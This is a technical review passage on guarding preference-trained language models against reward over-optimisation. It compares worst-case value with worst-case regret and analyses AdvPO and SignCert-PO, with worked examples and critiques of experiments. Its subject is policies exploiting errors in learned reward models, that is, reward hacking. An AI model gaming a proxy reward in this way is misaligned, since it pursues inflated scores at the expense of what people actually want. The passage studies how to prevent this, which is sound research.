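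The remedy is to train an explicit reward model, then train the policy so that its implicit reward matches it. For each pair of responses, the distillation loss is the squared difference between the reward model's score gap and the policy's implicit reward gap. The target is now finite, and developers can compute all the reward model's scores once, before policy training starts. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also provides evidence that an explicit reward model helps. DPO's implicit reward did worse than an explicit reward model when either the prompts or the responses changed.

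The robust version maximises the policy's worst-case improvement over a family of reward models. Fisch and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a KL penalty to the distillation loss. In their experiments, distillation performed about as well as earlier methods when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better than DPO when they were biased. The protection depends on the family containing at least one reasonable proxy for the true preferences, and Mandal and colleagues object that it is unclear how to choose such a family.

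### Responses absent from the data

If the comparisons encountered in use have a distribution within ρ of D0, the reward model's average loss on them is guaranteed to be at most the robust loss. This limits how badly the model predicts preferences, but bounding the policy's true reward also requires an argument about which responses the policy gives.

Suppose the data contain only comparisons between responses A and B, and A won them all. A reward model scores A at 5 and B at 0, so its loss is 0.007 on every comparison. Every reweighting of the data gives the same average, so the robust loss is 0.007 for every ρ. The loss does not depend on the score of a third response, C. A real reward model would score C by generalising from the comparisons, but the robust loss would still not limit the error in that score.

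Suppose the reward model gives C a score of 6 when its true reward is 0, and scores the other two answers correctly. With a uniform π0 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy under these scores answers C 88% of the time and A 12%. Its value is 5.9 under the learned reward but 0.6 under the true reward, which is below π0's true value of 1.7.

Robust DPO has the same problem. This policy's implicit reward is exactly 5 higher for A than for B, so its robust DPO loss is also 0.007. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that when no response appears in more than one comparison and the policy is flexible enough, some policies that minimise the ordinary DPO loss give nearly all their probability to responses absent from the data. These policies have almost no loss on any comparison, so reweighting the comparisons cannot rule them out.

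A Wasserstein set can include responses that are not in the data if they are close to ones that are. Its protection depends on whether the chosen distance reflects how annotators would judge the new responses.

Having a few comparisons of a response may not be enough either. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) constructs cases with three responses in which a single misleading comparison can make DPO favour a poor response. The trained policy then has at least about a 10% chance of earning a true reward more than 0.15 below the best achievable, on a scale from 0 to 1. This can happen no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains, and even if the best policy is close to π0 in KL divergence.

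*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) lowers each response's reward by an allowance κ(y), which is larger for responses with few comparisons. The robust policy is then the DPO policy with each probability multiplied by exp(−κ(y)/β) and rescaled. The evidence from language models is thin, since a reweighting test left preference accuracy unchanged at 58%. The theorem also requires a chain of comparisons linking all the responses, which excludes any response that nobody has compared. If a developer applied the formula to such a response anyway, its allowance would be zero, as if its score were certain.

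## Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Under the l1 ball with δ = 0.4, the policy with the best worst-case value splits evenly between A and B. It guarantees 0.7, while the greedy policy guarantees 0.6. But the split earns 0.1 less than the greedy policy if the learned rewards are right, and 0.3 less if A's true reward is 1.4. Neither loss lowers its worst-case value, because it still earns more than 0.7 in both cases. Training for worst-case value can therefore make a policy too cautious, since it improves the result under the least favourable rewards no matter how much the policy loses under the others.

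Regret takes those losses into account. The regret of a policy π under a reward r is the gap between π and the best policy for the same reward:

Reg(π, r) = max over π′ of ⟨π′, r⟩ − ⟨π, r⟩.

Worst-case regret is the maximum of this gap over the uncertainty set. Below, the value-robust policy is the one with the highest worst-case value, and the regret-robust policy is the one with the lowest worst-case regret.

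Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, trace worst-case value to Wald in 1945 and worst-case regret to Savage, who introduced it in 1951 because Wald's criterion seemed too conservative. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, add that Savage suggested regret without endorsing it. They also describe the certificate that regret provides. If a policy's worst-case regret is R and r* lies in the set, no other policy can beat it by more than R under r*. The policy can still be bad, because every policy has zero regret when all possible responses to a prompt are equally bad.

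A practical advantage of a regret certificate is that it doesn't require fixing a zero point for the reward, because adding the same number to every response's reward changes both terms of the regret equally. The certificate holds as long as r* plus some constant lies in the set.

### The l1 regret formula

Wang and colleagues derive the worst-case regret for one prompt, which is enough because a sufficiently flexible policy can treat each prompt separately.

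1. Fix an alternative policy π′ and an error vector Δ. The gap between the two policies is ⟨π′ − π, r̂⟩ + ⟨π′ − π, Δ⟩. By the dual-norm formula, the adversary can make the second term as large as δ times the largest absolute entry of π′ − π.

2. The resulting expression is convex in π′, so its maximum is at a corner of the set of policies. The corners are the policies that always give one particular response i.

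3. For such a policy, π′ − π equals 1 − π(i) at response i and −π(j) at every other response j. The other probabilities add up to 1 − π(i), so none of them can exceed it. The largest absolute entry is therefore 1 − π(i).

Putting these together,

worst-case regret of π = δ + max over i of [r̂(i) − δ·π(i)] − ⟨π, r̂⟩.

The adversary does best by raising the score of a single response by the full δ, choosing one that has a high learned reward but that the policy seldom gives. It raises B to 1.2 against the greedy policy, whose expected reward is then 1.0, for a regret of 0.2. It raises A to 1.4 against the even split, whose expected reward is then 1.1, for a regret of 0.3.

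| Policy | Learned value | Worst-case value | Guaranteed gain over uniform π0 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Value-robust (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Regret-robust (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

To see that no policy has a worst-case regret below 0.15, suppose the adversary raises A by 0.4 a quarter of the time and B by 0.4 the rest of the time. A and B are then both worth 1.1 on average, so no policy can average more than that. The best policy for each reward earns 1.4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, which averages 1.25. Every policy therefore has an average regret of at least 0.15, and its worst-case regret cannot be lower than its average. A single reward function was enough to prove a policy optimal for worst-case value, but this proof needs a mixture because under any single reward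 function some policy has zero regret.

The second step of the derivation makes regret easy to compute for a single prompt, because with n responses there are only n corners to check. In a process with many steps, the corners are all the policies that never randomise, and even 10 states with five actions each give almost 10 million. Regan and Boutilier therefore use integer programming to search for the worst alternative, whereas worst-case value can be computed with linear programs alone. Their exact method is practical only for small problems.

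### Water-filling

Wang and colleagues also solve for the best policy. If r̂(i) − δ·π(i) ≤ t must hold for every response at a chosen level t, then each response that scores above t needs a probability of at least (r̂(i) − t)/δ. To meet this requirement with the least loss in expected estimated reward, the policy gives each response only the minimum probability it needs and adds the remainder to the highest-scoring response.

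Lowering t reduces the second term of the regret formula but moves probability from the top response to others, which reduces the learned reward. If t falls by a small amount, the learned reward falls by that amount times the sum of r̂(top) − r̂(i) over the responses above t, divided by δ. So lowering t is worthwhile as long as this sum is less than δ and there is enough probability to meet every minimum.

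In the example, t starts at 1.0. Only A scores above 0.8, so only A needs probability until t falls to 0.8. The gap between A and B is 0.2, which is less than δ = 0.4, so t can go lower, and B then needs some probability too. At t = 0.7, A needs 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and B needs 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. These add up to 1, so the solution is (0.75, 0.25, 0).

The name "water-filling" comes from picturing t as a water level and the learned rewards as columns that rise above it. As δ grows, the level falls and more responses get positive probability. For δ below 0.2, the policy is greedy. From 0.2 to 1.4, B's probability is 0.5 − 0.1/δ, which increases smoothly from zero. At δ = 2, the policy is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which still orders the responses by learned reward, while the value-robust policy is already uniform.

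### When regret gives the worse protection

Whether worst-case value is more cautious than worst-case regret depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Under an l∞ ball, every policy has the same penalty, so the value-robust policy is greedy and doesn't hedge. Wang and colleagues show that for regret, an l∞ ball of radius δ leads to the same policy as an l1 ball of radius 2δ. For δ = 0.4, that policy is (0.625, 0.375, 0), and its learned value is 0.925. Its worst-case value over an l∞ ball of any radius is therefore 0.075 below the greedy policy's.

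Kurtz and van Parys object to regret because it gives the most favourable scenarios as much weight as the least favourable ones, so a decision-maker may accept a worse outcome in a bad scenario to avoid missing a gain in a good one. In their main example, a planner must place a service hub without knowing exactly where the customers will be. The hub with the lowest worst-case regret has a higher worst-case cost at every radius than the hub the planner would choose by trusting the prediction.

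This cannot happen with the l1 ball if we evaluate both policies at the training radius δ or a larger one. Water-filling gives probability only to responses that score within δ of the top response. Moving probability p from the top response to one of these lowers the learned reward by at most pδ and lowers the penalty by pδ. The regret-robust policy's worst-case value is therefore at least as high as the greedy policy's.

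The stronger argument for worst-case value applies when some responses' scores are less reliable than others. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes two actions, one of which has a slightly higher but much less certain learned reward, and recommends the other. Suppose A's learned reward is 1.0 but could be wrong by 0.4 in either direction, while B is worth exactly 0.9. The value-robust policy always chooses B. The regret-robust policy chooses A 62.5% of the time, because A might be worth 1.4.

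If A is as likely to be worth 1.4 as 0.6, it is reasonable to choose A often. But optimisation selects for responses whose scores are too high, so a response at the top of the learned ranking is more likely to be overestimated than underestimated, which favours B. Worst-case regret does not account for this selection when it is computed over a set that allows equal errors in both directions.

Regan and Boutilier avoid the problem in their experiments. They asked a simulated user yes-or-no questions about rewards in 20 random decision processes and computed a new policy after each answer. Policies chosen by regret ended up much closer to optimal than those chosen by worst-case value, and finding a policy with no regret took, on average, fewer than 100 questions about 50 unknown rewards. However, they drew the true rewards and the bounds on them at random, so overestimates were not especially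 common among the rewards that mattered.

### Two certificates and their coverage coefficients

Wang and colleagues state both certificates for the set in which the average error under the data distribution μ is at most ε. The average is now over prompts as well as responses. Let J(π) be the learned value of π averaged over prompts.

For worst-case value, the single-prompt formula carries over, with the absolute coverage coefficient C(π) now the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses:

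worst-case value of π = J(π) − ε·C(π).

The adversary can put all the error on the prompt and response where the ratio is largest.

For regret, what matters is how much two policies differ. The relative coverage coefficient C(π′, π) is the largest value of |π′(y|x) − π(y|x)|/μ(y|x), and

worst-case regret of π = max over π′ of [J(π′) − J(π) + ε·C(π′, π)].

The coefficients also bound how far each robust policy's true value can fall below that of π\*, the best policy under the true reward. For the value-robust policy, the bound is 2ε·C(π\*). Its true value is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the worst-case value of π\*, which equals J(π\*) − ε·C(π\*). The true value of π\* is at most J(π\*) + ε·C(π\*), and subtracting gives the bound. For the regret-robust policy, the bound is 2ε times the largest C(π′, π\*) over policies π′ that are optimal for some reward in the set.

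The second limit can be much smaller if training keeps the policy close to π0. Suppose μ and π0 are uniform and ε = 0.4/3, which reproduces the l1 ball of the example. Suppose also that training can move at most 0.1 of the probability. Under every reward in the set, the best such policy moves 0.1 from C to A or B. The absolute coefficient of π\* is then 3 × 0.433 = 1.3, and the limit on its shortfall is 0.35. The possible best policies differ by at most 0.1 on any response, so the relative coefficient is 0.3 and the second limit is 0.08.

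Without a restriction on the policy, the advantage disappears. The candidates for the best policy are then always answering A and always answering B. Both coefficients equal 3, and both limits are 0.8. For a language model, even two similar policies can have an enormous relative coefficient, because a single response can cause this if it is very rare in the data and noticeably more probable under one of the policies.

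### If the learned ranking is right

Reward models learn from comparisons, so they may rank responses correctly even when the sizes of their scores are wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that if r* ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order as r̂, the regret-robust policy has at least as high a true value as the value-robust policy for the same l1 ball.

The proof compares how much probability each policy gives to the top responses. The value-robust policy divides its probability equally among the top m responses, for some m. The regret-robust policy uses at most m responses and never gives a lower-ranked response more than a higher-ranked one. For every j, it therefore gives the top j responses together at least as much probability as the value-robust policy does. For instance, if r* = (1.0, 0.5, 0.4), the regret-robust policy earns 0.875 and the value-robust policy earns 0.75.

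But the greedy policy earns 1.0 in this case, because always giving the top response is optimal when the ranking is right. The theorem therefore compares two forms of protection in a situation where neither is needed.

The theorem does not cover a wrong ranking. If r* reverses the whole order, the same proof shows that the value-robust policy does at least as well. If only part of the ranking is wrong, the outcome depends on which part:

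| True rewards of A, B and C | Greedy | Value-robust | Regret-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0.2), A overestimated | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| (1.0, 0.2, 0.8), B and C swapped | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The first row is the kind of error that causes over-optimisation, and here the value-robust policy does best.

### The training algorithm

A language model has far too many possible responses for water-filling, so Wang and colleagues use the regret formula to modify the reward instead. They build on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO without a separate value network. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, 16 in their experiments, and scores them. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of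 the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a response's probability by more than about 20% in one round.

Minimising worst-case regret is the same as maximising

⟨π, r̂⟩ − max over i of [r̂(i) − δ·π(i)].

The gradient of the second term is equivalent to a bonus of δ for the response that attains the maximum. Under the greedy policy in the example, this response is B, and the bonus raises its reward from 0.8 to 1.2. Training then moves probability from A to B until A has probability 0.75 and B has 0.25.

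A group of 16 samples will usually not include the response that attains the maximum. The researchers therefore replace the maximum with a soft maximum,

τ · log Σ exp((r̂(i) − δ·π(i))/τ),

where the temperature τ controls the smoothing. The bonus for response i becomes δ·σ(i), with σ(i) proportional to exp((r̂(i) − δ·π(i))/τ), so all the responses now share the bonus. With τ = 0.1, the greedy policy's rewards change from (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) to about (1.05, 1.15, 0.20). Training settles at about (0.89, 0.11, 0), which hedges less than the exact solution. Above a temperature of about 0.18, it doesn't hedge at all in this example.

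Each training step then has four parts.

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy and sample a group of G responses from it.
2. Score the responses and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to one within the group. Call the rescaled probabilities p(k).
3. Compute u(k) = exp((r̂(k) − δ·p(k))/τ)/p(k), divide by the sum of these values to get a weight w(k), and add a bonus of δ·G·w(k)·p(k) to each response's score.
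4. Compute advantages from the new scores and make the usual GRPO update.

Dividing by p(k) in step 3 corrects for likely responses appearing more often in the sample. This adds negligible computation, because the model already computes the probabilities when it generates the responses.

The connection to the exact regret is loose, though, because the soft maximum can exceed the true maximum by up to τ·log n, where n is the number of possible responses. For responses of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000, log n is about 1,500. The main experiment uses τ = 2, so the error could be as large as about 3,000, while the rewards in that experiment change by 1 to 3.

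The bonus formula is also fragile. If one response in the group is a million times less probable than the others and the scores are similar, its u(k) dominates the sum and every bonus becomes almost zero, so Step 4 becomes ordinary GRPO. Long responses often differ in probability by far more than a factor of a million, so the size of the correction in practice may depend on details of the code.

Training also does not produce a certificate for the finished model. Computing the model's worst-case regret would require finding the largest value of r̂(i) − δ·π(i) over all possible responses, including those nobody has sampled.

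### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of robust training in the same experiment as the ensembles, with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the policy and prompts from a public dataset of human comparisons. The learned reward model had about 184 million parameters, and a separate gold model measured the results. The two models agreed on which response was better in 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs. Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, as a gain over the initial policy, along with the learned reward and KL divergence at that point.

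| Method | Peak gold gain | Learned gain at the peak | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, soft maximum | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret-robust, hard maximum | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Value-robust | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The hard version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, did much better than value-robust training but worse than plain GRPO, so replacing value with regret was not enough. The improvement over GRPO also depended on the soft maximum and on a radius that grows as the policy moves away from π0.

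The low score of value-robust training looks more like a result of severe over-optimisation than of excessive pessimism, which is the researchers' explanation. An overly cautious policy should have a lower learned reward or stay close to π0. The value-robust policy roughly matched the best method on learned reward and KL divergence, yet its gold reward was 0.64 lower. The value penalty may cause this by pushing probability away from the most likely response even when that response is good.

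The advantage also depended on the quality of the reward model. All the methods performed similarly with a larger reward model that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs. With a weaker one that agreed on 73.6%, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more.

As well as scoring the results, the gold model labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the reward model, and the researchers describe using it to set the initial radius and choose the other settings. They tried 20 combinations of settings for the soft version with a growing radius but describe no similar search for PPO, GRPO or the ensembles. They mention only one held-out set of prompts, so the final scores may come from the same 512 prompts used for tuning. A developer who cannot observe r* would have to choose the settings some other way.

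Reporting peaks overstates the results a developer could expect, because finding the peak requires the gold reward. Each peak is also the highest of about 60 noisy values, measured every five updates. None of the runs used a KL penalty. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that this matters little for the peaks, but it matters more for the policy at the end of training.

The 0.16 lead over GRPO is promising for such a small change to the algorithm, but it comes from one small language model and one gold model. No one appears to have replicated it independently yet.

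### Other evidence on pessimism

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more cautious training can make later over-optimisation worse. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters by DPO at three strengths of the KL penalty, then continued training against an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of over-optimisation rose with the strength of the earlier penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146. But three results in random order would be increasing one time in six, and the gap between learned and true reward was negative for most of the training. The experiment also did not test worst-case value, so it provides little evidence for choosing between value and regret.

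*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives a more relevant result by training for worst-case value with a different uncertainty set. The adversary can choose any reward function that has a given correlation with r̂ on the reference policy's behaviour. The set therefore excludes rewards that contradict r̂ where the reward model is most reliable, but it does not restrict rewards for behaviour the reference policy never produces.

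Liu and colleagues tested their method on five tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and RLHF, where a model with 70 million parameters supplied the learned reward and one with 8 billion supplied the true reward. Their policies had better worst-case values than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and they describe the policies' true rewards as competitive. The better worst-case values are unsurprising, because they measured them over the kind of set they had trained against. The true rewards are more informative and suggest that value-robust training need not sacrifice much performance. They chose the correlation by worst-case performance, without using the true reward. They did not compare their method with regret-robust training.

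Considering too broad a set of rewards can lead to excessive caution. One remedy is to consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time in the traffic task. This gave the best results when the adversary could use only those features, but the advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature missing from the list.

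## Certificates from perturbing the reward model's parameters

The uncertainty sets so far constrain the rewards directly, with one number for each possible response. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so some methods define the set over the reward model's weights instead.

Most reward models have the form r̂(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + c. A large network turns the prompt x and response y into a vector of features h(x, y), usually with a few thousand entries. The last layer, called the head, takes their weighted sum, with weights w, and adds a constant c. Changing w by Δ changes the score of every response by Δ · h(x, y), so the errors in different responses' scores are coupled. For example, if one feature measures length, changing its weight raises or lowers the scores of all long answers together, on every prompt.

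### The confidence ellipsoid in AdvPO

AdvPO, short for adversarial policy optimisation, is the training method in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. Its starting point is that the comparisons say little about the head's weights in directions of feature space that they rarely cover. The researchers summarise the coverage in a matrix,

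M = λI + Σ h hᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the responses in the reward model's training data and λ is a small positive number. The uncertainty set is an ellipsoid that contains every head w′ with

(w′ − w)ᵀ M (w′ − w) ≤ δ².

These heads can change the score of a response by at most δ · √(hᵀM⁻¹h). Suppose λ = 1 and the data contain 99 responses, all with features (1, 0). The score of another response with features (1, 0) can change by at most 0.1δ, while the score of a response with features (0, 1) can change by up to δ.

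A theorem connects the ellipsoid to the true reward r*. If the network is infinitely wide and meets a technical condition, r* differs from r̂ by at most this amount plus a constant, with a probability that depends on δ. The researchers drop the constant because it doesn't affect how responses rank by uncertainty. A lower bound on the true reward would have to include the constant, but they give no numerical value for it.

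The matrix M can also make the head look more certain than it is, because M counts each response separately, while comparisons give information only about the differences between responses. If every comparison is between two polite answers, politeness counts as well covered in M, even though no annotator has chosen between a polite answer and a rude one.

### AdvPO's worst case

Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of some reference responses, such as the preferred answers in the data. Under the learned reward model, the policy's gain over the references is w · g. AdvPO maximises the lowest value of w′ · g for w′ in the ellipsoid, minus the usual KL penalty.

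The lowest value has a closed form. Writing Δ = w′ − w, the change in the gain is Δ · g, which equals the inner product of M^(1/2)Δ and M^(−1/2)g. The first of these vectors has length at most δ, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the gain falls by at most δ times the length of the second. Hence

worst-case gain = w · g − δ · √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The adversary achieves this with w′ = w − δM⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g). This is the dual-norm formula again, applied to average features instead of response probabilities. During training, AdvPO scores every response with w′ and updates w′ as the policy changes.

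AdvPO uses the same head for all responses, so it is less pessimistic than methods that penalise each response for its own uncertainty. Suppose M is the identity and the policy gives two responses equally often, with features that differ from the references by (1, 0) and (0, 1). Penalising each response separately gives an average penalty of δ. AdvPO's penalty depends on the average difference, (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the penalty is 0.71δ.

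Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested AdvPO with 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the conference version of this work. The uncertainty estimate had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the gap between learned and gold reward on two datasets. For an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, the correlation was 0.79 on one dataset and −0.59 on the other. However, both the uncertainty and the gap tend to rise during training, which by itself produces a high correlation.

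The researchers also compared policies trained on real human preferences. GPT-4 judged the responses, and people judged those on which GPT-4 was inconsistent. On 100 summarisation prompts, AdvPO beat PPO 75 times and lost 18 times. Against a version of PPO that also used the reference responses, it won 55 times and lost 39 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers chose δ² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by watching training runs, so the theorem's probability does not apply to the trained policy.

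### The radius at which an advantage changes sign

Ono and colleagues point out that AdvPO needs the reward model's training data, which developers often don't have if someone else trained the model. Their method, SignCert-PO (sign-certified policy optimisation), needs only the reward model's head and the responses sampled during training. It focuses on the sign of each advantage, because the sign determines whether an update makes a response more or less likely.

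They start from Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. For a group of K responses to the same prompt, with average features h̄, the advantage of response j is

A_j = w · (h_j − h̄).

Changing the head by Δ changes this advantage by Δ · (h_j − h̄). If Δ has length at most δ, the change is at most δ‖h_j − h̄‖, and the adversary achieves it by pointing Δ along h_j − h̄ or directly against it. The advantage can therefore reach zero only when δ is at least

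R_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

This is the certified sign-preservation radius. It is small when a response scores close to the group average or has unusual features.

SignCert-PO then replaces each advantage with its worst case over the ball ‖w′ − w‖ ≤ δ. For a positive advantage the worst case is A_j − δ‖h_j − h̄‖, and for a negative one it is A_j + δ‖h_j − h̄‖. Both equal

(1 − δ/R_j) · A_j.

In the running example, suppose there are two features, quality and length, with weights w = (1, 0.5), and let δ = 0.25.

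| Response | Features | Learned reward | Advantage | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 1.6) | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| B | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| C | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | −0.47 | 0.82 | 0.69 | −0.32 |

A's advantage shrinks by four fifths, because its length makes it unusual. B's changes sign, so training now makes B less likely.

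Suppose the true head is (1, 0.25), which gives length half as much credit. The true rewards are then 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, the familiar case in which A's score is 0.4 too high. B is the best response, yet SignCert-PO lowers its probability and raises A's. All three learned advantages already had the right sign (the true ones are 0.07, 0.27 and −0.33). The learned reward wrongly ranks A above B, which a test of signs does not detect.

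The sign becomes wrong later in training, once the policy has almost stopped giving C. In a group that contains only A and B, the learned advantages are 0.1 and −0.1, but the true ones are −0.1 and 0.1. Both radii are 0.12, and the new advantages are −0.11 and 0.11, so SignCert-PO now corrects the error.

Ono and colleagues do not set negative weights to zero, so the rule also jumps where the learned advantage crosses zero. With B's features, a learned advantage of 0.01 becomes −0.16 and one of −0.01 becomes 0.16. For responses close to the group average, the direction of the update still depends entirely on the sign of the learned advantage, which is unreliable at this radius.

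### The idea's origin in randomised smoothing

The certified radius comes from image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to the image many times and return the class that the network chooses most often. With two classes, if the winning class has probability p under the noise, no change to the image shorter than

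s · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The proof finds the worst case among all classifiers that would produce the same p. The classifier that a given change affects most has a flat boundary perpendicular to that change. A change of length t lowers its probability of the winning class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/s), which stays above one half as long as t is below the radius. The proof holds for any network, which is the method's great strength. Its drawback is the amount of sampling it requires. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to keep the risk of a false certificate at 0.1%.

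SignCert-PO adds the noise to the head's weights w instead of the input. A_j is linear in w, so under the noise it keeps its sign with probability Φ(|A_j|/(s‖h_j − h̄‖)). Substituting this for p cancels s and gives R_j. Cohen and colleagues had already noted that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged and that the radius is the distance to the boundary. SignCert-PO therefore needs no sampling, but it lacks the generality that makes smoothing useful for deep networks.

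The two certificates also differ in what the perturbation represents. For images, it represents an attacker's change, which must be small to go unnoticed, so the radius has a natural scale. For the reward model's head, it represents the model's error, which has no such limit.

### One adversary for all responses

AdvPO's adversary chooses one head for the whole policy, while SignCert-PO's can choose a different head for each response. Ono and colleagues argue that a shared adversary cannot separate reliable scores from unreliable ones.

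Their argument uses a ball of heads with radius δ and no reference responses. The adversary minimises w′ · ĥ, where ĥ is the policy's average feature vector, so it moves w by δ directly against ĥ. The score of every response y then falls by

δ · h(y) · ĥ/‖ĥ‖.

This correction depends on how far the response's features extend in the direction of the policy's average features, not on the response's advantage. In the example, a uniform policy has ĥ = (0.4, 0.53), and the adversary's head is (0.85, 0.3), which lowers B's score by 0.12. The score of a response with features (0, 0.6) would also fall by 0.12, although its radius against the same group average is 0.90 and B's is only 0.20.

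Applying the shared adversary to a group's total advantage doesn't help either. The advantages in a group add up to zero for every head, so the adversary can't lower the total.

Ono and colleagues illustrate the difference with eight possible actions, two of which have high learned rewards but negative true rewards. Plain training converged on these two bad actions. The shared adversary helped somewhat, and SignCert-PO earned the highest true reward. However, the researchers had given the bad actions unusual features, the case the radius is designed to detect.

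The shared adversary distinguishes between responses more than Ono and colleagues suggest, because responses with different features get different corrections. In the running example, its head scores A, B and C at 0.65, 0.68 and 0.17, ranking B first, as the true reward does. SignCert-PO, with the same δ, pushes B down. A shared adversary also gives a lower bound on the policy's value that holds for every reward in the set. When each response has its own worst-case head, the modified advantages generally do not come from any single reward function, so together they provide no information about the policy's value. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their version is more conservative than one with a shared head and leave the shared version to future work.

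### What the radius certifies

The certificate covers the sign of one response's advantage within one sampled group. If some head within R_j of w gives the true rewards of that group, up to a constant, the learned sign is right. It does not cover the size of the advantage or the value of the trained policy.

Such a head may not exist, because no head can score a correct answer and a subtly wrong one differently if their features are identical. Pythia 1B, one of the models in the experiments, has 2,048 features, so for a group of eight responses some head will usually reproduce the true rewards exactly. But that head may be far from w, and the next group may need a different one. There may be no single head, however far from w, that gives the true reward for every prompt.

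SignCert-PO sets the allowed change δ so that a fixed share q of the responses in each batch have a radius below δ, and it reverses the updates for exactly those responses. This choice of δ uses no evidence about the reward model's errors, so at q = 0.4 the method reverses 40% of the updates even if the reward model is perfect.

Measuring changes to the head by their ordinary length is also somewhat arbitrary. If we multiply the length feature by 10 and divide its weight by 10, every score stays the same, but A's radius falls from 0.31 to 0.03. B's falls by a different factor, so the weights change even when δ is a share of the batch. An ellipsoid like AdvPO's largely avoids this problem. Ono and colleagues derive a version of their radius for an ellipsoid built from the feature differences in the comparisons. Under their approximation, a radius of 2 in this version corresponds to a 2.3%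 chance that the sign is wrong. They do not use this version for training because it requires the reward model's data.

A certificate for the head also doesn't cover errors in the rest of the network. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the radius for changes to all the weights is never larger than the radius for changes to the head. They could not compute the radius for all the weights during training because it needs a separate gradient for each response, which used too much memory.

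### Does the radius predict real errors?

A radius without a guarantee could still be a good measure of confidence. Ono and colleagues sampled eight summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts from TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and sorted the summaries into ten groups by radius. Summaries with a larger radius more often had the same advantage sign under the gold model. The rank correlation between the radius and how often the sign stayed the same was 0.72 when the researchers added random noise to all the reward model's weights, and 0.67 when they added noise to the input. The correlation for weight noise stayed stable during policy training.

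Agreement with the gold model is more relevant than the noise result, because adding noise tests only whether the reward model is stable, and a stable score can be wrong. However, when a response scores far above or below its group, its advantage is more likely to have the right sign under any reasonable reward model, so part of the agreement may come from the size of the advantage alone. The researchers found that advantage size differed strongly between responses with high and low weights, while distance from the average features was nearly the same.

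A later paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), bases the weights on prediction intervals for the rewards instead of on changes to the head. It treats the width of each interval as measurement noise and shrinks the advantages of responses with wide intervals.

### Training results

Ono and colleagues trained policies from two open model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, on TL;DR and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. A gold model labelled pairs of responses. They started the learned reward model from the same base model as the policy and trained all of the reward model's weights, not just the head. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the final policy's response to the dataset's reference answer.

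| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 37.8% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 48.6% |

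SignCert-PO also led narrowly with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on both datasets. It took about as long per step as Dr.GRPO, while AdvPO took roughly 50% longer. Two other judges, one of them a model unrelated to any used in training, ranked the methods they compared on Pythia 1B in the same order. But the researchers had to write their own versions of AdvPO and BSPO, and they chose every method's settings using the gold model's evaluations, which a developer would not have.

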